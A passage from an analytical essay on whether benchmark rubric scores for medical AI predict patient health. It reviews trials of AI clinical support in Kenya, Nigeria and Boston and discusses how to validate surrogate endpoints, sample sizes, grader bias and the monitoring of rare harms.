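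Despite those error rates, few patients reported problems. Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, and 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.23). Similar shares of each group also made an unplanned return visit (6.0% and 6.2%) or went to another clinic (3.0% and 2.9%). About 61% of patients did not answer the call, so Korom and colleagues treat all these results as exploratory.

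Even if treatment errors caused every case in which a patient did not feel better, and AI Consult prevented these errors as often as any others, a 13% cut in errors would lower the share of such patients only from 4.3% to about 3.8%. The study found this difference, but its data are nearly as consistent with no effect.

One patient measure, whether patients sought care elsewhere, may improve when care gets worse. Patients who were prescribed a medicine the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere than patients prescribed only appropriate medicines (7.9% against 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they had got the medicine they felt they needed. If so, a tool that stops needless antibiotics could improve patients' care while leading more of them to go to other clinics.

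The expert ratings have weaknesses too. The physicians saw only the notes, and clinicians with AI wrote longer ones, with a median of about 600 characters by the end of the study compared with 490, so some of the improvement could be in documentation rather than care. Pairs of physicians agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained a treatment error (kappa 0.22), though this should obscure a difference between the groups rather than create one.

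GPT-4.1's ratings of the same kind of notes showed 21.5% fewer treatment errors with AI, a larger reduction than in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues mention Goodhart's law as a possible reason, because the clinicians using AI had revised their notes in response to another OpenAI model. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The effect of AI Consult depended on more than the model. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4% (interval −3% to 11%). Penda then began coaching clinicians and showing them how often they left red alerts unresolved. The 13% reduction comes from the next seven weeks. The intervals overlap, so the effect may not have changed between the two periods. If it did, GPT-4o's rubric score could not have predicted the change, because the score was the same in both.

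### A randomised trial with treatment failure as the outcome

Four days after the quality-improvement study ended, Agweyu and colleagues began a trial of AI Consult in 16 Penda clinics. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit and lost contact with only 90.

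The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and dying. It also included safety events such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription, so it did not measure health alone. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which reported events counted as treatment failure, without knowing the patient's group. They also rated the notes of 2,000 visits.

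| | With AI | Without AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better rating for diagnosis | | | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Better rating for treatment plan | | | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospital admission or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

An odds ratio of 1.71 is a substantial improvement. If the panel had approved half the treatment plans written without AI, it would have approved about 63% of those written with AI. Treatment failure did not differ significantly between the groups, and patients were equally satisfied with their visits.

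Agweyu and colleagues also looked at several decisions for which good care is easier to define, and AI Consult did not clearly improve any of them. With AI, officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults and began treatment for 23 of those 132 patients. Without it, they diagnosed 5.5% and began treatment for 36 of 153. Rates were similar for correct use of antibiotics in feverish patients (42% with AI and 46% without), diagnosis of malnutrition in children, and misuse of malaria drugs. Some of these comparisons involve fewer than 200 patients per group, but the one for new blood pressure diagnoses involves about 2,800.

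Officers with AI classified fewer patients as at risk of diabetes (50% against 54%). This may not be a worse result, because Agweyu and colleagues think the tool may have identified some of these patients as already having the disease. The gain was clearer in antibiotic spending, which fell by 15 US cents per patient, while the AI cost 4 cents.

The officers often did not fully follow the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them wholly or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified 72% of the time. The trial therefore tested AI Consult as busy officers used it, and patients might have benefited more if the officers had followed more of its good advice.

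### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Treatment failure was slightly more common with AI in the raw counts, which give an odds ratio of about 1.08. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77, which suggests a benefit. The most likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585.

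Invented numbers show how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with milder cases | 3 of 300 (1.0%) | 12 of 900 (1.3%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,300 (2.5%) | 28 of 1,300 (2.2%) |

AI cuts the failure rate by a quarter in each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with AI because most of the AI group attended the clinic with sicker patients. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the distortion.

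In the real trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, which fits this explanation. This is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Uneven numbers of patients per officer may also have contributed.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate, and Agweyu and colleagues had planned this kind of analysis, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment deserves some caution. The trial also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. These are tiny shares of the patients, but the difference of 32 equals about a third of the roughly 100 failures in each group. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Readers could not tell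 from this that the AI group had more failures.

### What the trial can tell us about expert ratings

The trial neither validates nor refutes expert ratings as a surrogate. Prentice's criteria require a demonstrated effect on the outcome, and the trial did not demonstrate one. However, the lack of a significant effect does not mean that better ratings do not benefit patients.

On the logarithmic scale, AI Consult's effect on ratings of the treatment plan was 0.54 and its effect on treatment failure was −0.26, which gives a relative effect (the ratio of the second to the first) of −0.49. At that ratio, doubling the odds of a better rating would multiply the odds of treatment failure by 0.71. But the uncertainty in the effect on failure alone gives a range of 0.46 to 1.10 for that multiplier, so expert ratings could be anything from an excellent guide to outcomes to a slightly misleading one.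 A trial-level analysis also has to fit a line through the results of multiple trials, and this trial provides only one point.

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.49. The interval for the main result has a lower end of 0.55. A second, Bayesian analysis gives an interval of 0.50 to 1.12, so a halving is at the very edge of the range consistent with the data. The researchers estimate between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. A gain in expert ratings of the size seen here is therefore unlikely to have prevented most short-term failures or to have accompanied a large increase in them.

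Agweyu and colleagues planned for failures in 2% of the control group and observed 2.0%, yet they attribute the lack of precision partly to a lower event rate than expected. The larger problem seems to have been the size of the benefit they assumed. If failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the earlier Penda study, the rate would drop from 2.0% to about 1.7%. That study's results appeared too late to inform the trial's design. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

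The 14-day limit could also hide benefits. NPR describes a four-month-old boy who came to a Penda clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose. An alert about his heart rate led the clinical officer to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. Without the alert, the boy would probably have gone home and recovered from his cold within two weeks, so a trial like this one would have counted his treatment as a success either way.

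Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the ratings for the 2,000 reviewed visits together with the patients' outcomes. Other researchers could then check whether patients with better-rated care had fewer failures. At a failure rate of 2%, they would have only about 40 failures, and the difficulty of each case could affect both the rating and the outcome.

### Ratings by physicians who examined the patient

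The Penda panels had never met the patients and based their ratings on notes that AI had helped to improve. In the trial, officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record. Ratings could therefore rise without a matching change in care. A study in Kano, Nigeria, tested for this problem by adding ratings from physicians who had examined the same patients.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, enrolled 660 patients at two private clinics. Each patient first saw a community health worker, who wrote a care plan, received feedback on it from a language model and then wrote a revised plan. A physician on site then examined the patient independently, provided treatment and later rated the two plans without being told which was which. Nobody used either plan to treat patients, so the study cannot show how the plans would have affected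 the patients' health.

In response to the feedback, the health workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of plans and the prescriptions in 54%. After 95% of visits, they said the model had helped them provide better care. The physicians on site found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the rate for the revised plans was only 0.9 percentage points lower, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The revised plans were slightly less likely to lack a needed medicine but included more tests that the physicians considered useless. These results cover only 450 patients because a software error showed physicians the original plan first during the opening weeks.

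Three academic physicians from a university and teaching hospital in Kano then reviewed the plans for 59 of the patients, and two of them rated each case. They read both plans, the on-site physician's notes and all the test results. Abaluck and colleagues had chosen cases in which the on-site physician saw serious harm in the original plan or a large difference between the two plans, so the 59 were not typical patients.

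| Effect of AI feedback in the 59 cases | Academic reviewers | Physicians on site |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Plans that risk short-term harm | −12.5 points | −5.0 points |
| Plans that risk long-term harm | −8.4 points | −6.5 points |
| Preference for the revised plan as less harmful | +25.4 points | −7.1 points |

All four of the academic reviewers' results are statistically significant and none of the on-site physicians' are, but this does not prove that the two groups disagreed about the feedback. The 12.2-point gap on errors has a margin of error of about 13 points if we treat the two estimates as independent. The evidence of disagreement is stronger in the last row, where the gap is 32.5 points and the margin is about 27. The academic ratings alone would suggest that the feedback clearly helped, but the ratings from physicians who had met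 the patients did not show a clear benefit.

Patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure seem to account for much of the difference. The feedback led health workers to do more for these patients, and the academic reviewers gave this extra care more credit than the physicians on site did. Abaluck and colleagues offer two explanations. The academic reviewers had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. Alternatively, the physicians on site may have learned from the patients that blood pressure was not their priority, or that more aggressive treatment was unlikely to work.

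Both explanations are plausible. Drug trials have shown that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes, which supports the academic reviewers. But patients benefit only if they keep taking the medicine, and someone who has talked to them may be better at predicting whether they will. The researchers themselves had told the model that high blood pressure was a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart trouble, and the model brought it up anyway. Only a study that followed the patients for years could show who was right.

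GPT-5 also rated the plans in the main sample. Its ratings, like those of the on-site physicians but unlike those of the academic reviewers, showed only small, non-significant reductions in harm. They were much harsher overall, flagging a risk of short-term harm in 96% of the original plans, compared with 52% for the physicians. At Penda, by contrast, AI raters had found larger benefits than physicians did, so AI raters do not consistently favor AI-assisted care.

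### What the laboratory tests showed

Abaluck and colleagues used laboratory tests to assess plans without relying on anyone's opinion of them. They offered patients with relevant symptoms tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, in addition to those the physicians had ordered. They could then count how many real cases each plan would have caught, and how many tests it would have used on patients without the condition.

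| | Malaria | Urinary tract infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| Tested under the original plan | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| Tested under the revised plan | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Tested under the physician's plan | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Patients without the condition | 560 | 339 | 400 |
| Tested under the original plan | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| Tested under the revised plan | 278 | 38 | 60 |
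| Tested under the physician's plan | 129 | 11 | 16 |

The feedback removed 22 unnecessary malaria tests but added 13 for urinary tract infection and 23 for anaemia. It led to the detection of only one more case each of urinary tract infection and anaemia. It also led to one missed malaria case. The feedback recommended confirming malaria with a test before treating it, but the health worker mistakenly deleted the test and kept the drug.

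Treatment did not improve measurably either. Across the three conditions, the original plans included the wrong treatment or wrongly omitted treatment in 7.4% of the cases checked. The feedback lowered this rate by 0.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The study took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon, so there was less room to improve malaria treatment than in the rainy season.

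These results agree better with the on-site physicians' ratings than with the academic reviewers'. But the on-site physicians were an imperfect standard, since they ordered a test for only 4 of the 49 patients with anaemia. The tests covered three conditions, but not high blood pressure, so they can't settle the disagreement over the 59 cases.

Abaluck and colleagues also examined why the feedback helped so little. The model made an average of 3.8 suggestions per patient for changing the plan. About 53% of these would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear direction. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions. Of the suggestions followed, 58% brought the plan closer, so the workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing the useful ones.

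Poor notes were part of the problem. When the researchers gave the model the physician's observations of the patient instead of the health worker's, its suggestions about tests improved. But it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have made the plan less like the physician's.

### Endpoints in other recent studies

Other recent trials have mostly measured earlier steps between advice and health. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) measured diagnostic accuracy. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* measured performance on written cases. A pilot trial in Japan, which Agweyu and colleagues cite, measured the quality of clinical notes and the time they took to write. The field experiment at the Sichuan hospital went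 further and measured prescriptions, tests and return visits.

Google's best-known clinical study used another set of endpoints. Its chatbot AMIE, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, interviewed patients before urgent appointments at a primary care practice in Boston, and their clinicians received the transcript and a summary. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reported on 100 patients who completed the chat. According to *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026), the version in The Lancet covers 98 patients who completed both the chat and the appointment, out of 114 enrolled.

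The main endpoint was safety during the conversation. A supervising physician watched every chat and never had to stop one under the study's rules, although supervisors corrected or added to as many as six. The transcript helped the clinicians who read it prepare in 33 of 44 visits. Patients' attitudes towards AI also improved. These measures concern something other than health, as does the title of Google's announcement of the publication, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026).

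Brodeur and colleagues also checked AMIE's diagnoses against patients' records eight weeks later. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. But the clinicians had seen this list before the appointment, so it may have influenced the final diagnosis. Evaluators who did not know the source of each plan found no significant difference in safety between AMIE's management plans and the clinicians', but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

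The study had no comparison group, so it could not have shown whether AMIE improved patients' health even if it had measured recovery. It also excluded emergencies, mental health complaints and pregnant patients. Google is now working with Included Health, a US healthcare provider, on a nationwide randomised study of AI in virtual care, according to Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*.

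None of these studies relates benchmark rubric scores to patient outcomes across models. Both Penda studies compared GPT-4o support with no AI support, the Kano study compared plans before and after feedback from a single system, and the Boston study tested only AMIE. They provide evidence on whether AI support helps at all, but not on whether a model that scores ten points higher would help patients more.

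## How to design a study that validates a rubric score

A hospital without medical AI could learn from one good trial in similar clinics whether AI advice is better than none. But a hospital that already has a model needs trials of several models to learn whether a higher-scoring one would make its patients healthier.

### Why it takes several model contrasts

A trial comparing one new model with one old model gives a single point for a trial-level analysis, and a line of any slope can pass through a single point. With two trials, the line fits both points exactly, so researchers can't measure the scatter around it. They need at least three trials to begin to estimate how far the next model might fall from the line.

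Three trials would still be far too few. Suppose researchers find a correlation of 0.85 between gains in score and gains in health, which IQWiG would call high. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.47 to 0.96 with ten contrasts and from 0.65 to 0.94 with 20, even if each trial were large enough to make estimation error negligible. Splitting one trial by hospital, as in the ovarian cancer analysis, would give more data points, but they would all come from the same change of model.

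*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies these statistics to AI products in general and treats every new model or prompt as a trial. It tests the method on 183 experiments in which a news site showed readers different headlines. An AI grader scored how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often they clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, but gains in score explained only about 2% of the variation in clicks. A headline would have needed an estimated gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale before the score could be relied on, so every headline would still have needed an experiment. The result is not surprising, because clarity and clicks are different goals, but completeness and recovery could be just as weakly related.

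Schultzberg also warns against pooling different classes of change. In one of his constructed examples, score gains explain none of the variation in outcomes within either of two classes, but 81% of it across both classes combined. The pooled figure is high because one class has both larger score gains and better outcomes on average.

Medical researchers could make this mistake by combining trials of AI against no AI with trials of one model against another. Suppose AI scores about 40 points higher than the advice patients would otherwise get and prevents four treatment failures per 1,000 patients, while new models score about 5 points higher than old ones and prevent no additional failures. A line fitted to all the trials would suggest that ten extra points prevent about one failure per 1,000 patients, even if the score were useless for choosing between models. Researchers should therefore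 decide which comparisons to combine before they see the results.

### Grading patients' own conversations

Individual patients have no benchmark scores, so researchers who want an individual-level association have to store real conversations, grade each one against written criteria and follow the patients. The results can also show which criteria are associated with recovery, although differences in case difficulty could produce these associations by themselves. Someone should therefore rate the difficulty of each case using only the information available before the AI gave its advice.

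Agweyu and colleagues plan to release de-identified clinical notes, AI advice and patient outcomes from their Kenyan trial. If the release covers the whole AI group, other researchers could grade the advice for 4,693 patients, 102 of whom had a treatment failure. If the odds of failure fell by about a quarter for each standard deviation increase in score, they would have an 80% chance of detecting the association, before accounting for clustering. But GPT-4o gave all the advice, so the data can't be used to compare models.

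Grading real conversations also complicates the trial-level analysis, because the errors in the estimated effects on scores and on health are then correlated. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which summarises the experience of 15 online platforms, describes a way to check how serious this is. Researchers randomly reshuffle people's group labels, so that the true effects are zero, and measure how strongly the estimated effects still correlate across experiments.

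One remedy is to split each trial's patients randomly into halves and estimate the effect on scores from one half and the effect on outcomes from the other, so that the errors in the two estimates are independent. Benchmark scores mostly avoid correlated errors because they come from separate test conversations. A good study would therefore use the benchmark score as the candidate surrogate and the transcript scores to help explain why it works or fails.

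Independent errors still make the relationship look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's main example, gains in score explain 60% of the true variation in outcomes. Real differences account for 80% of the observed variation in score gains and 50% of the observed variation in outcomes, so an analysis that ignored the noise would find an R² of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. Researchers can correct this by subtracting the known error variances, but the correction is imprecise when there are few trials.

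### Checking the benchmark first

Trials are expensive, so researchers should try to reject a poor rubric before they involve patients. Raman and colleagues propose a staged evaluation that starts with a BenchmarkCard. The benchmark's designers fill in the card once, and each hospital then judges whether the answers hold for its own use. For a clinic that wants to offer a chatbot to parents of sick children, a card for HealthBench might look like this:

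| Question | HealthBench | Does it hold at the clinic? |
|---|---|---|
| Where do the conversations come from? | AI models, and people probing for weaknesses | No, worried parents will write the messages |
| How much of the conversation counts? | One reply to the last message | No, parents will ask and answer further questions |
| Who decides what to do? | Nobody, since the grader judges only the text | No, the parent decides |
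| What does the score measure? | The weighted share of criteria met | No, the clinic wants children to recover |

Raman and colleagues call the first two rows task assumptions, which researchers can test with conversations alone. The other two are outcome assumptions, which require data on what people do and what happens to them. The clinic would first collect a sample of real conversations, measure how much the model's performance drops, and improve the model or the benchmark. It would then rank the outcome assumptions by importance and test the most important in behavioural studies or randomised trials, unless published evidence already covers them.

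This is a sensible order of work, but Raman and colleagues go too far in suggesting that a clinic can safely deploy a model once the remaining drop in performance is small enough. A model can do as well in the clinic as on the benchmark without making patients any healthier than the old model did. Their formal test of task assumptions also has the weakness of Prentice's criteria, since a small sample can easily miss a difference between real and test conversations. They acknowledge that they have not yet validated the cards.

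The first stage should also include planted errors, as in Farrow and colleagues' tests of HealthBench. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) suggests refining this method by having an AI model damage texts to several known degrees, then checking whether a metric tracks the severity. A medical version could raise a child's ibuprofen dose by 10%, double it, or multiply it by ten. If the score doesn't fall for the tenfold dose, the rubric isn't ready for a trial. Researchers also need to count the errors that models make on their own, as Zhao and colleagues did.

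The grader needs a separate check. *LLJ Cards* (2026), which proposes standard documentation for AI graders, notes that people often use a grader in new settings without retesting it, assuming earlier studies have validated it. A small bias can reverse a comparison. In an example from Schultzberg, a grader recognises 90% of the old model's good answers but only 87% of the new model's, perhaps because the two models' styles differ. The new model's answers are good 2 percentage points more often, but the grader's results show a loss of 0.25 points. More test conversations would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

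Physicians can detect such a bias by grading a sample of answers from both models. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses a small sample with more trustworthy labels to correct a cheap grader's scores. On general chat prompts, labels for 5% of the answers were enough to rank pairs of AI systems correctly 99% of the time. The method uses a new sample for each system, because a correction that works for one can fail for another.

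### Real users and live services

If a rubric passes these checks, researchers can test it in an experiment like Bean and colleagues', using written scenarios and members of the public. The difference is that they would use several models chosen for their different rubric scores. Nobody's health is at risk, and doctors can agree on the right decisions beforehand. If a 20-point difference in score does not change what people decide, it probably won't change their health through those decisions, and a large trial would be hard to justify.

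The next stage is to randomise patients to different model versions within a service they already use. Online platforms routinely test other changes this way, and Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year. A health service that plans to introduce a new model gradually could choose at random which patients get it first, while the rest keep the current version.

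Outcome data are harder to get than users. A chatbot company can see a conversation but not whether the person later went to hospital, so it would need users' consent to phone them or link their medical records. A hospital or clinic network has the records but usually has fewer patients than a chatbot company has users. A partnership between the two seems the most practical way to get enough users and their outcomes.

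Researchers should include models whose scores differ widely and rose for different reasons, including training on rubrics. Deliberately giving patients a bad model would be unethical, but including older versions still in ordinary use could widen the range of scores.

### Pooling the contrasts and predicting a new one

Small trials can contribute to a pooled analysis if they measure compatible outcomes. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) advises researchers who use a surrogate to consider collecting data on the target outcome too, even when the trial is too small to detect an effect on it. If every trial of medical AI that relied on expert ratings or rubric scores also recorded treatment failures, these trials would gradually supply the data points for a trial-level analysis.

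The companion checklist for finished trials, CONSORT-Surrogate, has 11 items. For a trial with a rubric score as its main endpoint, the most relevant ones would require the report to:

- name the score as a surrogate, and name the patient outcome it replaces, in the abstract
- cite evidence that the score is valid for this kind of model, patient and setting, or state that there is none
- explain whether the trial was large enough to show the smallest gain in score that predicts a benefit
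- discuss whether the number of patients and length of follow-up could reveal harms
- describe any plans to verify the result on the patient outcome, and how others can get the data
- state whether participants knew before enrolling that the trial would measure a surrogate

Manyara and colleagues found no published trial that handled the last item well enough to use as an example. The checklists cover reporting, not study design, so researchers can comply by stating that nobody has validated their score, which would still be useful to a hospital reading the results.

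The last stage is to test the fitted line in a new setting, such as another country's clinics with another developer's models. Researchers should publish their prediction before the outcomes are known. In the earlier invented example, a 20-point gain predicted an odds ratio of 0.76 for treatment failure, with a standard error of 0.10 on the logarithmic scale. A new trial with 10,800 patients per group would have about the same standard error. Any result between 0.57 and 1.00 would be consistent with the prediction, so even a finding of no benefit would barely count as evidence against the score. A convincing confirmation would take a larger trial or several of this size.

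### How many patients a contrast needs

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the approximate number of patients per group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the outcome rates with the two models. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², for a 5% significance level and 80% power. In the table, the first three rates are close to those at the Kenyan clinics and the last is invented.

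| Outcome | Rate with old model | Patients per group to detect a 25% fall | Patients per group to detect a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission or death | 0.4% | 54,700 | 371,400 |
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 10,800 | 73,100 |
| Unplanned return visit | 6.0% | 3,500 | 23,400 |
| Blood pressure still too high after six months | 50% | 240 | 1,600 |

Detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5% therefore takes about 10,800 patients per group if each patient's outcome is independent. When researchers randomise clinicians, as in Kenya, they need more patients, because those who see the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. With m patients per clinician, the sample must be 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large, where ρ is the intracluster correlation, a measure of this similarity. With 90 patients per clinician and a ρ of 0.01, this factor is 1.89, so the trial needs about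 20,400 patients per group and about 450 clinicians in total.

Agweyu and colleagues assumed a smaller factor, 1.5, and a much larger benefit, a halving of treatment failure. Their target was 9,000 patients in total. They report that detecting modest differences in rare clinical events would take more than 100,000 patients. The first row of the table is consistent with this estimate, since two groups of 54,700 make about 109,000 patients before adjusting for clustering.

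Comparing two models can be easier in one respect than comparing AI with no AI. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians because a clinician who had learned from the AI with one patient might treat the next differently without it. When both groups have AI and the screens look the same, a service could randomise individual patients, and differences between clinicians would largely cancel out. Clinicians might still apply some of what they learn from the better model to patients in the other group. The bigger problem is that outcomes probably differ less between two good models than between AI and no AI, and halving the expected effect roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

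A trial-level analysis would need even more patients. Ten separate contrasts with 10,800 patients per group would take 216,000. A single trial of 11 models would need only about 119,000, because the ten new models could share one comparison group. The analysis would have to account for the correlated errors that sharing creates across the ten contrasts.

### Cheaper outcomes

Trials that measure common outcomes need far fewer patients, as the table shows. Blood pressure is an especially useful outcome because drug trials have already linked it to strokes. If a better model leads clinicians to prescribe the same drugs to more of the people who need them, that link should mostly hold. But such a trial would cover only people with high blood pressure, and a model can improve its advice on hypertension while giving worse advice on children with fever. Researchers would therefore need several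 condition-specific trials, ideally for conditions that make up much of a clinic's work.

Laboratory tests like those in the Kano study are more objective than ratings, but they cost money and cover only a few diseases. Return visits cost almost nothing to count but are hard to interpret, as at the Sichuan hospital. Researchers should therefore phone at least a random sample of the patients who don't return to find out why. Agweyu and colleagues consider the choice of a main outcome for general-purpose AI in primary care an open question.

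*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to combine several early measures. Researchers could use existing medical records to learn how the risk of hospital admission within a year depends on, for example, symptoms on day 3, return visits, and blood pressure after a month. In a new trial, they would collect only these early measures, calculate each patient's predicted risk, and compare the average risk between models. In a job training experiment in California, employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the effect over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the full nine years of data.

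*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method:

- Who gets which treatment in the trial does not depend on anything unmeasured that affects the outcome. Randomisation takes care of this.
- The treatment affects the later outcome only through the early measures.
- The early measures predict the later outcome in the same way in the old records as in the trial.

Adding early measures makes the second assumption more plausible but does not guarantee the third, which could fail if a new model changes what a return visit means, for instance by sending anxious patients back for reassurance. Unmeasured differences between patients, such as frailty, can also confound the estimate. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), such confounding can exaggerate the long-term effect and even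 produce the surrogate paradox.

Results outside medicine are mixed. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment on the music service Pandora, in which methods based on observational data often gave biased estimates, some with the wrong sign. They also found that the early value of the outcome itself is often hard to improve on as a predictor. In 200 Netflix experiments, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched decisions based on two months of data 95% of the time. By analogy, treatment failure at day 3 might predict failure at day 14 as well as an elaborate index would.

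Early and late effects are more likely to have opposite signs when a change affects content quality. Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking of posts for a random group of users. Their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. A chatbot that reassures everyone might please patients at first and harm them later, so at least some trials need long follow-up.

Researchers can check an index of early measures against the real outcome once it is known. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from the index after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. A medical index could include the score of each patient's conversation as one early measure. If the score didn't improve the prediction once the index included symptoms and return visits, there would be little reason to keep it.

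### When the model changes

The Kenyan trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and OpenAI had newer models by the time the results appeared in 2026. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for that moment, not a fixed estimate of what AI can do. McKinney and colleagues suggest locking the model version during an evaluation. Locking the version makes clear what the researchers tested, but it is often a model few people still use.

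If the model isn't locked during a trial, the result is hard to interpret. If it changes three times, for example, the trial measures the combined effect of all the versions used. Sigerson and colleagues list estimating the effect of the final version, or of each change, as an open problem in the field.

Evidence from earlier versions can apply to the next one if the new change is effectively another draw from the same population of changes. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in his paper. Researchers can partly test it by fitting the line to older contrasts and checking whether it predicts the latest one, or by comparing the slope for new models with the slope for new prompts. A developer's first use of rubrics in training should count as a new class of change from the start.

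A hospital that accepts updates on scores alone soon can't check whether that rule works. Once everyone has the new model, there is no comparison group, and the hospital has outcome data only for updates that scored too low to skip a trial. Schultzberg proves that these data are compatible with any rate of mistakes among the accepted updates, from none to all. He recommends running trials on a random sample of the accepted updates.

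A health service could run such an audit by keeping a random 10% of patients on the old version for a few months. To detect a fall in the treatment failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5%, it would need about 6,700 patients on the old version and 60,000 on the new one. An even split would require fewer patients in total, but this design gives most patients the new version, which the service expects to be better.

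Comparing each version only with its predecessor can also miss a slow decline. If five updates each raised the odds of treatment failure by 5%, together they would raise the odds by 28%. Trials with 10,800 patients per group would probably miss every 5% increase. Comparing each update with the same old version would make the total increase easier to detect, for as long as the developer still offers that version.

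### Harms too rare for a trial

Suppose a model seriously harms one user in 50,000. Among the 230 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week, that would be 4,600 people. A trial with 10,800 patients per group would most likely include no such case. Even if none occurred in the group using the model, the true rate could be as high as one in 3,600. Agweyu and colleagues caution that finding no difference in serious events does not show that care is equally safe with AI.

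Researchers can estimate rare harms by studying the steps that lead to them. Suppose one user in 1,000 has an emergency, and 5% of these people get wrong advice to wait from the old model, compared with 2% from the new one. Among all users, the error rate falls from one in 20,000 to one in 50,000, a difference too small for an ordinary trial to detect. But researchers could detect the difference in advice with about 590 emergency conversations per model. They could then run an experiment with real users to estimate how many people follow advice to wait, and use hospital records to estimate how much a delay worsens the outcome. Multiplying these estimates gives a rough figure for harm that the trial would miss.

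This approach works only for harms that somebody has thought of. To find others, researchers can compare the conversations of patients who went to hospital or died soon after using the service with those of similar patients who did not. The comparison can reveal a repeated mistake, such as playing down chest pain in young adults, and developers can then write test conversations to check for it in the next version. It can't prove that the advice caused the harm, because sicker people also ask different questions.

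Trials also need a way to stop early. In Kenya, an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. A service that randomises model versions should have a similar board that can see the conversations as well as the outcomes, since it may find a dangerous answer in the transcripts long before anyone is hurt.

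## What deployers and regulators require, and what they should demand

Studies to validate a rubric score take years, so hospitals and regulators have to decide about AI advice before the results arrive. Drug regulators have long faced the same problem. Under a programme that began in 1992, the FDA approves some drugs on surrogates that nobody has fully validated, on condition that the companies later test whether patients benefit.

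### What drug regulators ask for in return

At the FDA, a validated surrogate, such as blood pressure, can support traditional approval. A surrogate that is only "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit" can support accelerated approval, which the agency reserves for serious or life-threatening conditions. The agency also considers how rare the condition is and whether patients have other treatments. Gonzalez and colleagues note that the FDA updates its table of accepted surrogates twice a year and ties the entries to particular contexts.

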